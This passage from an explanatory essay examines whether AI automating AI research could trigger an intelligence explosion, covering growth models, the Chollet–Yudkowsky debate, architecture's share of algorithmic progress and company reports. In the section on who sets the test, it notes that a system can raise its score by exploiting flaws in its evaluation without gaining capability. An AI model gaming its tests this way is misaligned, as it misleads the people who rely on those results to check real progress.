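$$\text{growth rate} = \frac{A_{n+1} - A_n}{A_n} = k A_n^{\varepsilon - 1}$$

The first line gives the efficiency after one more round of research. The constant $k$ sets the starting speed, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the feedback: if efficiency rises by 1%, the next round's improvement is about $\varepsilon$% larger. With $k = 0.1$, the growth rate per round is:

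| Feedback $\varepsilon$ | When $A = 1$ | When $A = 4$ | When $A = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 20% | 40% |

In the first row, past progress makes each new improvement larger, so there is a feedback loop. But the improvements grow proportionally more slowly than the total, so the growth rate falls. In the last row, each gain speeds up the next.

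The middle row is exponential growth, which need not be dramatic. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The account grows exponentially, but its owner does not experience a "wealth explosion".

The model is a simplified version of one in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call growth with $\varepsilon$ above 1 a self-sustaining acceleration, and split the feedback into two parts:

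$$\varepsilon = \text{effect of past ideas} + (\text{effect of AI on research} \times \text{effect of algorithms on AI})$$

The first part, the contribution of past ideas, exists even if AI does no research. It is low when the easy ideas have already been found, and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors it is well below 1. The second part comes from algorithms improving AI, which then improves research. In a made-up example, past ideas contribute 0.4, AI's effect on research is 0.8, and the effect of algorithms on AI is 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth fades. If AI becomes twice as useful in research, the total rises to 1.2 and growth accelerates.

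For NASNet the second part is zero, because an image classifier does no research. For a language model it can be positive, but an intelligence explosion also requires it to be large enough. Cunningham and colleagues therefore reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even a machine that does all the research may not cause one if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the threshold at the point where gains in research ability outweigh the rising difficulty of progress, whatever level of intelligence that takes.

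### Why such loops might stall

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted the essay at length and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

Chollet accepts that self-improving systems exist and thinks they are common. For example, better factory robots build even better ones, and science produces tools that speed up science. But he says such systems usually improve linearly or level off. In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he explained that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

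Architecture search can make the choice of architecture very fast, but it leaves the data, the hardware and the final training run unchanged, which limits how much it can speed up AI research. Suppose a project has two necessary steps that take 50 hours each, and AI speeds up only one of them. Making that step ten times faster cuts the total from 100 hours to 55, and even making it a million times faster would leave the total above 50.

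Yudkowsky replies that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often succeed, which is why the world economy has kept growing exponentially instead of stopping when one resource ran short. He also objects that Chollet treats all feedback loops alike, when some, such as nuclear chain reactions, are dangerous because they are fast. If AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use today's computers, he would expect progress to speed up by less than that, perhaps 50 times.

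Architecture search is a weak parallel to AlphaGo Zero, which Yudkowsky uses to show how quickly a machine can pass human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. A finished game of Go has a clear winner and each game takes little compute, so a program can test itself an enormous number of times. Testing an architecture takes far more compute.

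Yudkowsky's reply shows that bottlenecks don't make a fast loop of AI improving AI impossible. But Chollet's argument fits architecture search well so far, because the gains from search have come from one part of a larger process.

Bentley's objection is more practical. He calls the idea that an AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense", because such a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a good argument against a system that improves itself in isolation, but a weaker one against a loop that includes people. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress can accelerate while people still do part of the work, provided AI helps enough with the rest. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility may pass to AI so gradually that there is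 never an obvious last model built by humans.

#### Who sets the goal, the space and the test

Another objection is that people decide which networks every architecture search can consider, how to evaluate them and what counts as a good one. On this view, the algorithm is just a tool, like software that finds the best dimensions for a bridge.

The objection is now weaker for the search space, since agents can draft one. Clune expected that researchers would at first have to supply the "materials" networks are made of, but that algorithms would eventually search for those too. People also set goals for human engineers, and we still say the engineers did the designing.

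Handing over the test would be much harder. A system can raise its score by exploiting a weakness in its test, without becoming more capable, and Live Science reports that this is already a known problem in AI development. In a loop where each generation chose its successor with the same faulty test, the error would carry over. Someone outside the loop has to check that the gains are real, which takes time and compute.

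### How much of AI's progress comes from architecture?

If better architectures contributed little to AI progress, automating their design could not drive a strong loop of AI improving AI. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that contribution for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

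Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer to see how much more compute it needed without them. They also compared how transformers and LSTMs improve as compute grows, and extended those trends to 2023 compute budgets. The compute savings multiply together, so the table uses logarithms to calculate each share.

| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the total |
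|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Smaller changes, such as activation functions and normalization | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

Architecture therefore accounts for most of the explained progress, but nearly all of that comes from the transformer, which people designed. Searches for language-model architectures have mostly produced changes like those in the third row. If this pattern continues, an automated loop would need to find rare new designs as important as the transformer, because refining the current design, which searches do best, would add much less.

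Searches that rely on small tests may also miss such a design. In the experiments, a transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The advantage grows with scale, so a small test understates it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some designs may even perform worse than existing ones at small sizes but better at large ones. A search like ASI-Arch's, which starts with very small networks, would discard them.

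The 352-fold figure is an extrapolation from networks with at most 29 million weights, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the transformer and the better balance between model size and data still accounted for most of the explained progress. Their total leaves a factor of 6.5 of the earlier estimate unexplained, which may come partly from better data. Their analysis stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and models trained to reason at length, so architecture's share of recent progress could be smaller.

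Their results also complicate the idea of compounding. Across a series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Some of the apparent yearly improvement in algorithms may therefore come from developers spending more on compute.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

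Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate the strength of the loop for AI research as a whole. They rearranged their condition for self-sustaining acceleration into three factors whose product must exceed 1:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set this to 1.
- **The effect of better algorithms on AI.** They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their value of 6.5 means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
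- **The effect of better AI on research.** This is the unknown. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive.

For a rough estimate of the last factor, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Later, Anthropic's own engineers reported in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

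The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and research also needs compute, which AI assistance does not supply. Technical workers surveyed in 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2% to 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates differ widely. Repeating the calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and leaving the remaining values unchanged, gives:

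| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (the value they used) | 15% |
| 10-fold (the whole training process) | 7% |

With the last estimate, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. The result also depends on when the productivity gain arrived. If all of it came during the last 8 of the 16 points, it would be 19% per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that it is getting stronger and could become so in the near future. Because the answer changes so much with the inputs, their conclusion about where the loop is heading is safer than their conclusion that it is probably not self-sustaining yet.

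#### What AI companies report

Company figures suggest that AI research is becoming more automated. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic reports that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers on deciding what to do next in AI research. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

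The companies' own tests are more mixed. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimize a piece of code or a training run, but they often fail at complex debugging. Using AI to improve AI could therefore lead to what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms without improving as much at other useful work.

Forecasts also differ. In a study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that the growth of effective compute (actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) mentions a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that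 automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but that statement includes no date or probability.

Architecture design may not be where such a loop speeds up first. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when the goal is to make a trained model run faster. They give architectures as an example where checking takes a lot of resources.
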